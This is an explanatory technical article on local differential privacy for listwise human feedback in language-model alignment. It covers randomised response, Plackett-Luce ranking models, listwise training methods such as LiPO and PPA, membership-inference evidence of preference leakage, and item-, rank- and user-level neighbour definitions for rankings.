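# Local differential privacy for ranked human feedback in language-model alignment, and why full rankings need heavy noise

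## Ranked feedback and local privacy: the background

Developers of language models ask people to judge the models' answers, then train the models towards the answers people liked. People often choose between two answers, but they can also rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, which is called listwise feedback. Local differential privacy (LDP) is a way to collect these judgements without learning any single one for certain. Each person's device randomly alters the judgement before sending it, by an amount that limits what any recipient can infer. For a choice between two answers, the device can flip a weighted coin to decide whether to reverse the choice. A full ranking needs far more noise, sometimes so much that the altered ranking conveys little more than a single choice would have.

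Suppose a rater ranks eight answers to the prompt "May a doctor help a terminally ill patient die?" The answers range from a refusal on religious grounds, through better palliative care and strict legal safeguards, to an unconditional yes. Her top choice reveals her position. The rest of her ranking reveals much more, such as whether she is more tolerant of a religious objection than a clinical one, and which compromises she would accept. A choice between just two of the answers would have revealed one bit of information.

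*Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers two ways this information could leak. The first is through the organisation that trains the model, which may be untrustworthy and receives the raw ranking, perhaps alongside an account name or a payroll record. The second is through an outsider who queries the finished model and infers the preferences in its training data from its behaviour, even if the trainer is trustworthy. The trainer can guard against the outsider by adding noise during training, but the only protection against an untrustworthy trainer is for the rater's own device to add noise before sending the ranking.

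Rankings of this length are used in practice. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had people rank between four and nine answers per prompt. Paid contractors do much of this work. Consumer products also collect preferences. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and asked which was better, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and uses the user's pick in training.

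### From judgements to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the oldest of the three training methods that matter here. Developers first train a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. They assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training lowers the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over many pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the language model towards higher scores while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. To use a ranking, developers split it into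 pairs, so a list of eight answers gives 28 pairs. InstructGPT's developers used all the pairs from one prompt in a single averaged update, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled these overlapping pairs through the dataset.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the same probability under a frozen reference copy. Then $r_\theta(y) = \log\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ measures how far training has raised an answer's probability above the reference. The DPO loss for one pair is

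$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[r_\theta(y_w) - r_\theta(y_l)]\bigr),$$

where the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a departure from the reference counts. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, work out what happens if somebody swaps the two answers. The gradient stays on the same line in parameter space and reverses its direction. So a wrong label pushes the model the wrong way, and by their formula it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model already had right. This matters for privacy because the simplest private methods produce wrong labels on purpose.

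Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on answers individually labelled good or bad, so it needs no pairs and suits feedback from a thumbs-up button. KTO takes the same quantity $r_\theta$ as DPO and compares it with $c_\theta$, its average over the data, which the optimiser treats as a constant. In Chen and colleagues' version, a good answer contributes the loss $\lambda_D[1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - c_\theta))]$ and a bad one contributes $\lambda_U[1-\sigma(\beta(c_\theta - r_\theta))]$, where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights. Training therefore pushes $r_\theta$ above the average for good answers and below it for bad ones. A developer can use a ranking of eight answers by labelling the top four good and the bottom four bad, but this discards the order within each half.

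### What local differential privacy promises

Let $Q$ be the randomised procedure on the rater's device, $v$ her true judgement, and $o$ whatever the device sends. The procedure satisfies $\varepsilon$-LDP if, for every two judgements $v$ and $v'$ that the guarantee covers and every possible output $o$,

$$Q(o\mid v) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, Q(o\mid v').$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the output is independent of the input, and a larger $\varepsilon$ lets the output depend more on the input. When a person chooses between two answers, the privacy guarantee has only one pair of possible judgements to cover. For rankings, someone has to decide which ones must be hard to tell apart from the output, and that decision determines how much noise the device adds.

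By Bayes' rule, the inequality limits how much the released data can change an observer's beliefs. Jiang and colleagues prove for a single preference that, whatever the observer sees and however much computing power they have, their odds afterward are between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$ times their odds before. At $\varepsilon = 1$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.72, so an observer who starts out undecided about which of two answers the rater preferred can end up at most 73.1% sure. One who starts at 80% can move up to about 92% or down to about 60%. LDP limits only what the released data add to what the observer already knows. It can't hide a rater's views on assisted dying from a colleague who already knows them from her newspaper columns.

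Differential privacy also has a central model, which most work on private training uses. In this model, a trusted party holds everyone's raw data and runs a randomised algorithm on it, and the output must look nearly the same if one record changes. Because the noise is added to a result computed from many people's data, the noise per person can be small. In the local model, noise is added to each record separately. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, define both models for preference data and treat the local one as the stronger guarantee, since protecting labels from the trainer also protects them from everyone downstream. The central model needs less noise, but it requires raters to hand over their data. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, point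 out that some raters may be unwilling to share raw feedback and that for others it may be illegal. The private version of DPO that Jiang and colleagues propose uses the central model, because the trainer reads the true labels and randomises the size and direction of each update.

Private versions of RLHF typically protect the whole training record, including the text. Chowdhury and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues instead treat the prompt and candidate answers as public and protect only the label, which records a person's judgement of those answers. This is often reasonable. In OpenAI's summarisation data, for example, the prompt is a public Reddit post, a model wrote the candidate summaries, and only the annotator's pick is personal. Protecting the text as well makes the trained model much less accurate. Jiang and colleagues applied the standard central method, which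 limits each example's gradient and adds noise in every direction of parameter space. Even at $\varepsilon = 16$, a very loose guarantee, a model with three billion parameters scored the human-preferred answer higher in 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% without privacy.

Label privacy assumes that the prompt is not sensitive, which can be false. Prompts sometimes come from users, who write about their own illnesses and marriages, and adding noise to the label does not hide what they wrote. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily reproduce text from the later stages of their training, and that string matching, the usual test, would have undercounted the recoverable data by a factor of at least ten.

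### Randomised response on one comparison

Randomised response is the simplest mechanism that satisfies the definition, and it predates the definition by four decades; Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. The device reports the rater's true choice with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the opposite choice otherwise. Dividing the probability of a true report by that of a false one gives exactly $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the mechanism uses up the whole budget and no more. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the device tells the truth with probability $e/(1+e)$, about 73.1%, and flips the answer the remaining 26.9% of the time. The rater can always say that the coin did it.

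The trainer knows the flip rate, so can correct for it on average. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the share of reports for A will be close to $0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.269$, or 63.9%, and anyone who knows the probabilities of keeping and flipping a label (0.731 and 0.269) can recover the 80%. Training a model takes more care than counting votes, because ordinary DPO on flipped labels has a bias that no amount of data removes, as Jiang and colleagues show. Chowdhury and colleagues built a loss for reward models that cancels the effect of the flips.

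What no correction can undo is the loss of information. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, $n$ randomised comparisons are worth only

$$\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right)^2 n$$

clean ones. The table applies that formula to a thousand comparisons.

| Privacy budget ε | Largest change in an observer's odds | Chance of a true report | Clean comparisons that 1,000 noisy ones are worth |
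|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.11 | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | × 1.65 | 62.2% | 60 |
| 1 | × 2.72 | 73.1% | 214 |
| 2 | × 7.39 | 88.1% | 580 |
| 4 | × 54.6 | 98.2% | 929 |

At a budget of 1, protecting a one-bit secret is thus equivalent to losing almost four fifths of the data. That may be acceptable with enough raters. But the effect of the noise grows steeply as the budget shrinks, as the table shows, so a mechanism that has to divide one budget among several questions makes the answer to each much noisier.

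### Noise for numbers and noise for choices

Two other mechanisms handle secrets larger than one bit. Both depend on the sensitivity $\Delta$, the most a quantity can change between two inputs that must be hard to tell apart.

The Laplace mechanism releases a number plus random noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric peak whose density at distance $z$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|z|/\Delta}$. Moving the peak by $\Delta$ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires. If a rater scores one answer from 1 to 5, the sensitivity $\Delta$ is 4, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.7, which is wider than the scale. For a vector of numbers, such as the positions of all eight answers, $\Delta$ is the largest possible sum of the absolute changes in the entries.

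Noise on a number makes little sense when the output should be an object, such as a favourite answer or a complete ordering. The exponential mechanism covers these cases. Its designer picks a score $u(v,o)$ for how well each possible output $o$ fits the true data $v$, and the mechanism draws an output with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\varepsilon\, u(v,o)}{2\Delta}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is now the sensitivity of the score. Good outputs are likelier, and no output is impossible. The 2 is there because a change of input can alter both the weight of an output and the total by which the mechanism divides. When that total is the same for every input, the designer can leave the 2 out. Take a rater who wants to release her favourite among eight answers, and let the score be 1 for her true favourite and 0 for the others. The total never changes, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the true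 favourite gets weight $e$ against seven weights of 1, and the device names it with probability 28%. Each of the other seven answers comes up about 10% of the time. The same budget that gave a true report nearly three times in four on a pair now gives a false one nearly three times in four, simply because there are more ways to be wrong.

If a device releases two noisy outputs about the same secret, with budgets $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, composition means that the two together satisfy the guarantee with budget $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. A rater who wants to report two comparisons with a total budget of 1 can use 0.5 for each, and then each report is true 62.2% of the time. A guarantee for one list can therefore mean little for a person who ranks many. Somebody who ranks a hundred lists at a budget of 1 each has a total budget of 100, and the resulting bound of $e^{100}$ on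 the ratio of output probabilities is too large to offer meaningful privacy.

By contrast, computation on the released noisy data doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as it doesn't go back to the original data. This property is called post-processing. A trainer who has received one noisy label can train on it for ten epochs, fit a reward model to it, and publish the dataset, and the rater's budget is still 1. Central training doesn't have this property by default. In the method of Jiang and colleagues, the trainer returns to the true label and draws new noise each time the label is used, so ten epochs would use ten times the budget, and they train for only one.

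### Evidence that preferences leak from trained models

A dishonest trainer already has the data, but whether an outsider can recover any of it from a finished model has to be tested. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exposing Privacy Gaps* using membership inference, an attack that tries to decide whether a given record was in the training data. Their attacker has a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, and access to both the trained model and a reference model. The attacker divides each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, then subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the preferred answer's. A large gap suggests that the model was trained on this pair.

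They measured the attack's success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training pair scores higher than a randomly chosen outside pair; guessing gives 0.5. For Mistral-7B and questions from Stack Exchange, the attack reached 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO. They attribute the difference to DPO training the language model directly on the preference pairs, whereas PPO uses the pairs only to train the reward model. The leak depends heavily on the task. On film reviews, where the model only had to write something positive, the same attack on the same model scored 0.56 after DPO. Mistral-7B had learned to tell preferred from rejected reviews within the first fifth of an epoch, and had little need to memorise individual ones.

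Feng and colleagues' attacker already knows which answer the person preferred and wants to know whether the pair was used in training, which is a somewhat different secret from the one in the opening example. Jiang and colleagues tried the more relevant attack, in which the attacker knows the prompt and both answers and guesses the preference. Any decent model helps with such guesses because it has learned what people generally like, so they counted only how much more the model improved accuracy on training pairs than on unseen pairs. On three datasets, this difference was 7 to 10 percentage points with plain DPO and 0.7 to 1.2 points with randomised response at $\varepsilon = 1$. On one of the three, a set of dialogues from Anthropic, the protection lowered the share of test pairs that a three-billion-parameter model ordered correctly from 64.8% to 60.3%. The attack was simple, and its designers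 call it a sanity check. A cleverer attacker might learn more from the unprotected model, but the bound for the protected labels would still hold.

Central training with noise does not always protect privacy well enough in practice. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeats the attack of Feng and colleagues with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 outside ones, and finds that differentially private fine-tuning did not weaken it enough. Training on artificial preference data, generated under a privacy guarantee, reduced the attack to nearly random guessing. All these attacks targeted pairs. Chen and colleagues expect rankings to expose more, which is plausible because one list of eight contains 28 pairs from the same person, but they do not test this with an attack.

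Reward models can also leak preference data, which makes the PPO result less reassuring. Many services have a model write several answers, score them all with a reward model and show the user the best. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) argues that each such scoring reveals a little about the preference data behind the reward model, and that the total leakage grows without limit as queries accumulate. Under LDP, the reward model is trained only on noisy labels, so using it to select answers is post-processing and doesn't weaken the rater's privacy guarantee, however many queries it handles.

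## What a full ranking adds to a single comparison

A rater who ranks eight answers picks one of 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible orderings. If all of them are equally likely, her ranking carries log₂ 40,320, or about 15.3, bits of information before any privacy noise is added. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit. The ranking orders 28 pairs of answers, but it carries less information than the 28 bits that 28 separate choices could provide.

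A full ranking of eight responses gives less information than 28 independent comparisons, because the pairs depend on each other. If a rater puts strict safeguards above palliative care, and palliative care above a refusal, then she has already put safeguards above the refusal. Twenty-eight independent choices could come out in about 268 million ways, and only 40,320 of those correspond to an ordering.

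Randomness in raters' choices reduces the value further. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the rewards of two answers differ by 0.2, a rater prefers the better one only 55% of the time. Her choice is one bit of data, but it contains less than a hundredth of a bit of information about which answer is better. Adjacent answers in a ranking of eight are often this close in reward. At the other extreme, if every rater puts the same garbled answer last, the trainer learns nothing new from its position.

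Rankings still take little effort to collect for the information they contain. Khalman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *LiPO* that an annotator ranking a list reads the prompt once for several answers. But according to *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), training methods typically reduce full rankings, partial rankings and top-k choices to pairs.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to lists. It describes a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best answer on the list, sets it aside, picks the best of those remaining, and carries on until one is left. At each step she picks answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its reward. The probability that she ranks $m$ answers in the order $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_m$ is therefore

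$$\prod_{k=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{r_{i_k}}}{e^{r_{i_k}} + e^{r_{i_{k+1}}} + \dots + e^{r_{i_m}}}.$$

Suppose the rater ranks three answers, safeguards (A), palliative care (B) and refusal (C), whose values of $e^{r}$ are 4, 2 and 1. She picks A first with probability 4/7 and then prefers B to C with probability 2/3, so she gives the order A, B, C with probability 8/21, or 38%. This is the most likely of the six orders, but she gives a different one 62% of the time, including the exact reverse about 5% of the time.

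With two answers, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. In a longer list, the chance that one answer ranks above another still depends only on the rewards of those two. A beats B two times in three whether or not C is on the list. This assumption is convenient but sometimes wrong. Suppose the developer adds a reworded copy of the safeguards answer. The model predicts that the copy will take first places from all the other answers in proportion to how often each ranked first, but in reality it would take them mostly from the original.

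In the same example, a trainer who treats the pairs as independent gets the wrong probability for a full ranking. Bradley-Terry gives probabilities of 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 4/5 for A over C. Multiplying them gives 36% for the order A, B, C, but the true figure is 38%. The missing probability goes to circular outcomes, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which are impossible in a ranking but would occur 18% of the time if the pairs were independent.

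### Fitting the whole ranking or splitting it into pairs

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyze theoretically how much this matters for training. They compare two ways to estimate a reward model from $n$ ranked lists. The full-likelihood estimator picks the rewards that make the observed rankings most probable under Plackett-Luce. The pair-splitting estimator, which InstructGPT's developers used, fits Bradley-Terry to all the pairs as if they were separate observations. Zhu and colleagues assume the reward is a linear function of $d$ fixed features, which amounts to training only the last layer of a language model.

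Both estimators converge on the true rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of pair splitting is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

and the bound for the full likelihood is larger by a factor of $m^2$, which is 64 for eight answers. Taken at face value, this says that pair splitting is much better. Zhu and colleagues think that their proof for the full likelihood is simply loose, and they show that with enough data the order reverses: the full likelihood has the smaller variance. In their simulations, with three features and between 10 and 500 lists, it also had the smaller error, and its lead was larger for lists of nine than for lists of four.

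The variance formulas show how much a longer list is worth, but the bounds don't, because neither bound shrinks as the lists get longer. In the simplest case, all $m$ answers have equal rewards and the trainer estimates each reward separately. A step of the Plackett-Luce model with $s$ answers left then contributes information proportional to $(s-1)/s$. A single comparison has one such step, with $s=2$, and contributes 1/2. A ranking of eight contributes 7/8 + 6/7 + … + 1/2 = 5.28, which is 10.6 times as much. For pair splitting, the corresponding multiple is $3m(m-1)/(2(m+1))$.

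| Answers ranked | Pairs implied | Separate comparisons it is worth, full likelihood | Separate comparisons it is worth, pair splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 28 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

A ranking of eight items is worth about ten separate comparisons, rather than the 28 pairs it contains, if each separate comparison is between a random pair from the same list and made by a new rater. Pair splitting loses only about an eighth of that, which helps explain why it has worked well enough in practice. These figures change when the rewards differ, and the advantage of the full likelihood depends on raters behaving as Plackett-Luce predicts. Very long lists also tire people. Zhu and colleagues restrict their theory to short lists and cite advice to elicit preferences over no more than seven options.

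A rater could instead name only her favourite of the eight, which carries at most three bits. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) compares this winner-only feedback with full rankings of one fixed set of items. In the paper's model, each item has a true utility, the rater adds fresh random noise of variance at most $V$ to each utility, and she ranks the items by the noisy totals. Plackett-Luce is the special case with Gumbel noise. The learner must recover the true order, but may swap items whose true utilities differ by less than a tolerance $g$.

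The learner needs a number of observations proportional to $V/g^2$ with full rankings and to $V/(P_{\min}\,g^2)$ with winners only, where $P_{\min}$ is the probability that the least popular item comes first. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With eight items, $P_{\min}$ is at most 1/8, so the second quantity is at least eight times the first. If the least popular item comes first 1% of the time, the second is a hundred times the first.

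That gap is so large partly because the goal counts a mistake at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top. A learner who sees only winners has to wait for rare wins to order two items that almost nobody picks first. A developer who wants a model to write good answers may not care which of two bad answers is worse. Alovisetti and colleagues note that earlier work using a criterion that allows such mistakes reported a rate that does not depend on $P_{\min}$.

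### Training methods that use the order

Two recent training methods use the full ranking and give more weight to the top of the list. Both score each answer as $s_i = \beta r_\theta(y_i)$, the quantity that DPO compares between two answers. Both also need a quality rating $\psi_i$ between 0 and 1 for each answer, which a developer can get from a reward model or derive from a person's ranking.

*LiPO* keeps the pairs but weights them. Its main method, LiPO-λ, multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

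$$\Delta_{ij} = \bigl|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\bigr|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the position of answer $i$ when the trainer sorts the list by the model's current scores. The first factor is large when the two answers differ a lot in quality, and the second when one of them is near the top. For the same difference in quality, a pair in positions 1 and 5 gets 34 times the weight of a pair in positions 7 and 8. LiPO-λ beat variants of DPO by a clear margin on several tasks. It also beat SLiC, a pairwise method that stops pushing two answers apart once the preferred one leads by a fixed margin.

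Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA), which Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025) propose in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, trains on normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure of search results, instead of the pairwise loss. An answer with quality $\psi_i$ at position $\tau_i$ contributes a gain of $2^{\psi_i}-1$ divided by $\log_2(1+\tau_i)$, so a good answer counts for less the further down it appears. NDCG is the sum of these terms divided by the largest sum any order could achieve. For three answers with quality 1, 0.5 and 0, the correct order scores 1. Swapping the bottom two lowers the score to 0.96, and swapping the top two lowers it to 0.83. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024), which also trains on NDCG, reports that NDCG tracks human preferences between models more closely than earlier methods'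 objectives do.

NDCG depends only on the order of the answers, so a small change in their scores usually leaves it unchanged, and the gradient is zero. PPA therefore replaces the sort with a smooth approximation that spreads each position over several answers, with most of the weight on those whose scores fit it best. For example, smoothly sorting scores of 9, 5, 2 and 1 gives 8.93, 4.94, 1.86 and 1.26. PPA then rescales the weights so that each answer's weights add up to one and no answer counts more than once.

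Zhao and colleagues motivate this with a weakness of averaged pairwise losses. If three answers should rank first, second and third but a model scores them 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the average DPO loss is 0.662. That is lower than the 0.693 for a model that scores all three equally, even though the last two answers are in the wrong order. The example shows that the average loss can be low despite a mistake, but not that DPO will leave the mistake uncorrected, since correcting it would lower the loss further.

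For their experiments, they collected eight answers per prompt for about 60,000 prompts and had a reward model rate each answer. They trained several models on these lists and counted how often judges preferred each trained model's answers to those of the same model before preference training. The judges were a second reward model and, on the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4. The table gives the win rates in percent.

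| Training method | Qwen2-0.5B, reward-model judge | Qwen2-0.5B, GPT-4 judge | Mistral-7B, reward-model judge | Mistral-7B, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 60.8 | 58.0 | 71.9 | 74.8 |
| DPO, best against each other answer | 60.3 | 58.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| DPO, all 28 pairs | 63.8 | 57.2 | 85.3 | 82.8 |
| SLiC, all 28 pairs | 63.3 | 61.0 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 62.3 | 58.7 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
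| Plackett-Luce likelihood | 63.0 | 57.1 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| PPA | 64.3 | 61.6 | 85.0 | 87.5 |

PPA has the highest win rate in three of the four columns, but its lead over the best pairwise method is always below one point. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat all-pairs DPO by 1.7 points on the AlpacaEval benchmark and lost to it by 1.5 on Arena-Hard. Human raters preferred PPA's answers to DPO's 55% of the time and to LiPO's 54%. They judged 300 pairs across three such matchups, so if each had about 100, chance alone could produce margins of that size.

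On Mistral-7B, going from two answers to eight made the biggest difference. Comparing the best answer with each of the other seven raised the win rate by about 12 points over a single pair. Using all 28 pairs instead of those seven added one point with one judge and lost four with the other. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the number of answers matters more than the number of comparisons. The seven-pair method requires only the best answer, so raters could have named their favourite without ranking the rest. On the smaller Qwen2 model, though, the reward-model judge showed no improvement over a single pair with seven pairs, but did show one with all 28.

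Some of the gain from training on lists may come from the extra text. Training Mistral-7B on eight answers per prompt took more than 11 hours, compared with three and a half hours for two answers. The gains generally shrink as lists get longer. On Qwen2, with the reward-model judge, PPA's win rate was 61.9% with two answers, 62.9% with four, 64.0% with six and 64.3% with eight. All-pairs DPO gained 2.5 points between two answers and four, but 0.6 between four and eight. SLiC did slightly worse with eight answers than with two.

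Listwise training has helped image generators too. In *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, a Plackett-Luce version of DPO consistently beat pairwise DPO on visual quality.

### Noisy and near-tied rankings

Zhao and colleagues' rankings were unusually clean, because one reward model produced all the ratings and the researchers always kept the two best and two worst answers to make good and bad easy to tell apart. Even so, PPA worked worse when they made its smooth objective follow true NDCG more closely. They suggest that several good answers had nearly equal ratings, and that forcing these answers into a strict order made the model less likely to produce some of them.

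Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, deliberately corrupted rankings in two ways. They either swapped the two adjacent answers with the closest ratings or moved a lower-ranked answer to the top. They trained models on lists of four answers, using either DPO on one preferred and one rejected answer or the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the whole ranking. They measured how well each model ordered new lists using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

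| Training rankings | Qwen3-0.6B, pairs | Qwen3-0.6B, lists | Qwen3-8B, pairs | Qwen3-8B, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| Wrong answer on top in every list | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.039 | 0.103 |

Training on clean lists helped the larger model, which ordered 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 66% after training on pairs, but it did not help the smaller model. Swapping close neighbours did limited damage, as expected if their order was already nearly random. Putting a wrong answer at the top erased most of what either method had learned, because the first Plackett-Luce step is a choice from the whole list. Lists were less affected than pairs by this error because the remaining answers were still in the right order. The kind of error therefore matters as much as the number of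 errors, including when a privacy mechanism introduces them.

Wu, Qian and colleagues propose hedging against wrong rankings. The trainer computes the Plackett-Luce loss for the observed ranking and for the worst possible one, which puts the answers in ascending order of their current scores. The training loss is a weighted average of the two, with a small weight, such as 5%, on the worst case. With wrong answers on top, this raised the 8B model's τ from 0.103 to 0.146, but on clean data it lowered τ from 0.362 to 0.347.

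In another experiment, the model wrote its own answers during training and a reward model ranked them. Without the correction, going from two answers to four did not reliably help. The reward model ranked the trained 8B model's answer above the original model's on 67.2% of prompts with two answers and 65.6% with four. With the correction, which put a 5% weight on the worst case, the figures rose to 69.5% and 71.9%, so four answers did better than two by 2.4 points.

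## Which rankings must look alike

The Protection that a privacy budget ε gives a ranking depends on which rankings must be hard to tell apart. A device that always reports the rater's true favourite satisfies the guarantee at ε = 0, the strictest possible budget, if the guarantee covers only pairs of rankings with the same favourite, because the report is the same for both rankings in each pair. If the guarantee covers all pairs of rankings, no finite ε is large enough. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to differential privacy, also treats the whole guarantee as dependent on the choice of neighbours, the pairs that must be hard to tell apart.

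Two rankings φ and φ′ are neighbours if the LDP inequality must hold between them in both directions. Chen and colleagues define three neighbour relations, called item-level, rank-level and user-level. We can compare them using the list on assisted dying, shortened to four answers: strict safeguards (A), palliative care (B), refusal (C) and an unconditional yes (D). The rater's true ranking is ABCD.

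### The three definitions

Under item-level privacy, two rankings are neighbours if moving a single answer, while the others keep their order, turns one ranking into the other. The ranking ABCD is a neighbour of BCDA because only A has to move, from first to last. It is not a neighbour of DBCA, because swapping A and D takes two moves.

There are 12 ways to move one of the four answers, but this counts each swap of adjacent answers twice, since moving A down past B gives the same ranking as moving B up past A. That leaves nine neighbours: BACD, BCAD, BCDA, ACBD, ACDB, CABD, ABDC, ADBC and DABC. *Ulam Sphere Size Analysis for Permutation and Multipermutation Codes Correcting Translocation Errors* (Kong, 2017) proves that a ranking of $m$ answers has $(m-1)^2$ neighbours. A ranking of eight answers therefore has 49 neighbours among the 40,319 other rankings.

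Under rank-level privacy, any two rankings of the same answers are neighbours. A ranking of four answers, such as ABCD, then has 23 neighbours, including its reverse, DCBA. This is ordinary LDP with a ranking as the private value. *Privacy Implications of Shuffling* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2021) states the standard definition for any pair of private values. Earlier work on combining voters' rankings also let a ranking change arbitrarily. *Private Rank Aggregation in Central and Local Models* (Alabi, Ghazi and colleagues, 2021) treats two collections of rankings as neighbours if they differ in one voter's ranking, however large the difference.

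Under user-level privacy, the private value is a person's whole profile of rankings $(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_N)$, and any two profiles for the same $N$ lists are neighbours. If she ranks four answers about assisted dying and four about abortion, she has 24 × 24 = 576 possible profiles, all of which must be hard to tell apart from the output. The definition hides her views but not how many lists she ranked or which prompts the answers were for.

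Papers use different names for these privacy levels. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), an "item" is one person's label on one comparison, so its item-level guarantee protects a complete judgement. The equivalent for a ranked list is rank-level privacy.

### Where the one-move relation comes from

The item-level relation predates its use in alignment. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Ranking Differential Privacy*, wanted to protect the position of any single item in a ranking. Earlier methods often protected the pairwise comparisons separately and added up their budgets, which can greatly overstate the total privacy loss. Xu and colleagues instead defined neighbours for the ranking as a whole. Write $\phi(i)$ for the position of answer $i$. Two rankings are neighbours if there is an answer $k$ such that, for every two other answers $i$ and $j$,

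$$\bigl(\phi(i)-\phi(j)\bigr)\bigl(\phi'(i)-\phi'(j)\bigr) > 0.$$

The product is positive when both rankings put $i$ and $j$ in the same order. So the two rankings must agree on every pair that doesn't include $k$.

This is the same relation as the item-level one. If only answer $k$ moves, every pair without $k$ keeps its order, so the condition holds. Conversely, if two rankings agree on every pair without $k$, deleting $k$ from both leaves identical lists, so moving $k$ turns one into the other.

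Xu and colleagues require "only one" such answer $k$, but their stated aim makes sense only if this means "at least one". Read literally, "only one" would exclude swaps of adjacent answers, because removing either of the two makes the rankings agree. A list of two answers would then have no neighbours and no protection.

Chen and colleagues present the item-level relation as their own and do not cite the earlier paper. Their contribution is to apply the relation to alignment and generalise it modestly. The 2023 definition applies to algorithms that output another ranking, whereas theirs allows any output, including a yes or no for each answer.

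Coding theorists had studied the same moves as errors in flash memory, which can store data in the order of its cells' electric charges. A cell that leaks badly can fall from first place to last while the others keep their order. Kong describes a 2013 proposal to count such a fall as one error. *Explicit Good Codes Approaching Distance 1 in Ulam Metric* (Goldenberg, Habib and Karthik, 2024) defines the resulting measure, the Ulam distance between two orderings, as the smallest number of relocations that turns one into the other.

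### Converting one guarantee into another

An item-level guarantee also limits what an observer can learn about rankings that are not neighbours. If φ is one move from ψ, and ψ is one move from χ, then applying the LDP inequality twice gives

$$Q(o\mid\phi) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,Q(o\mid\psi) \le e^{2\varepsilon}\,Q(o\mid\chi).$$

For rankings $k$ moves apart, the same argument gives a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. This property is group privacy.

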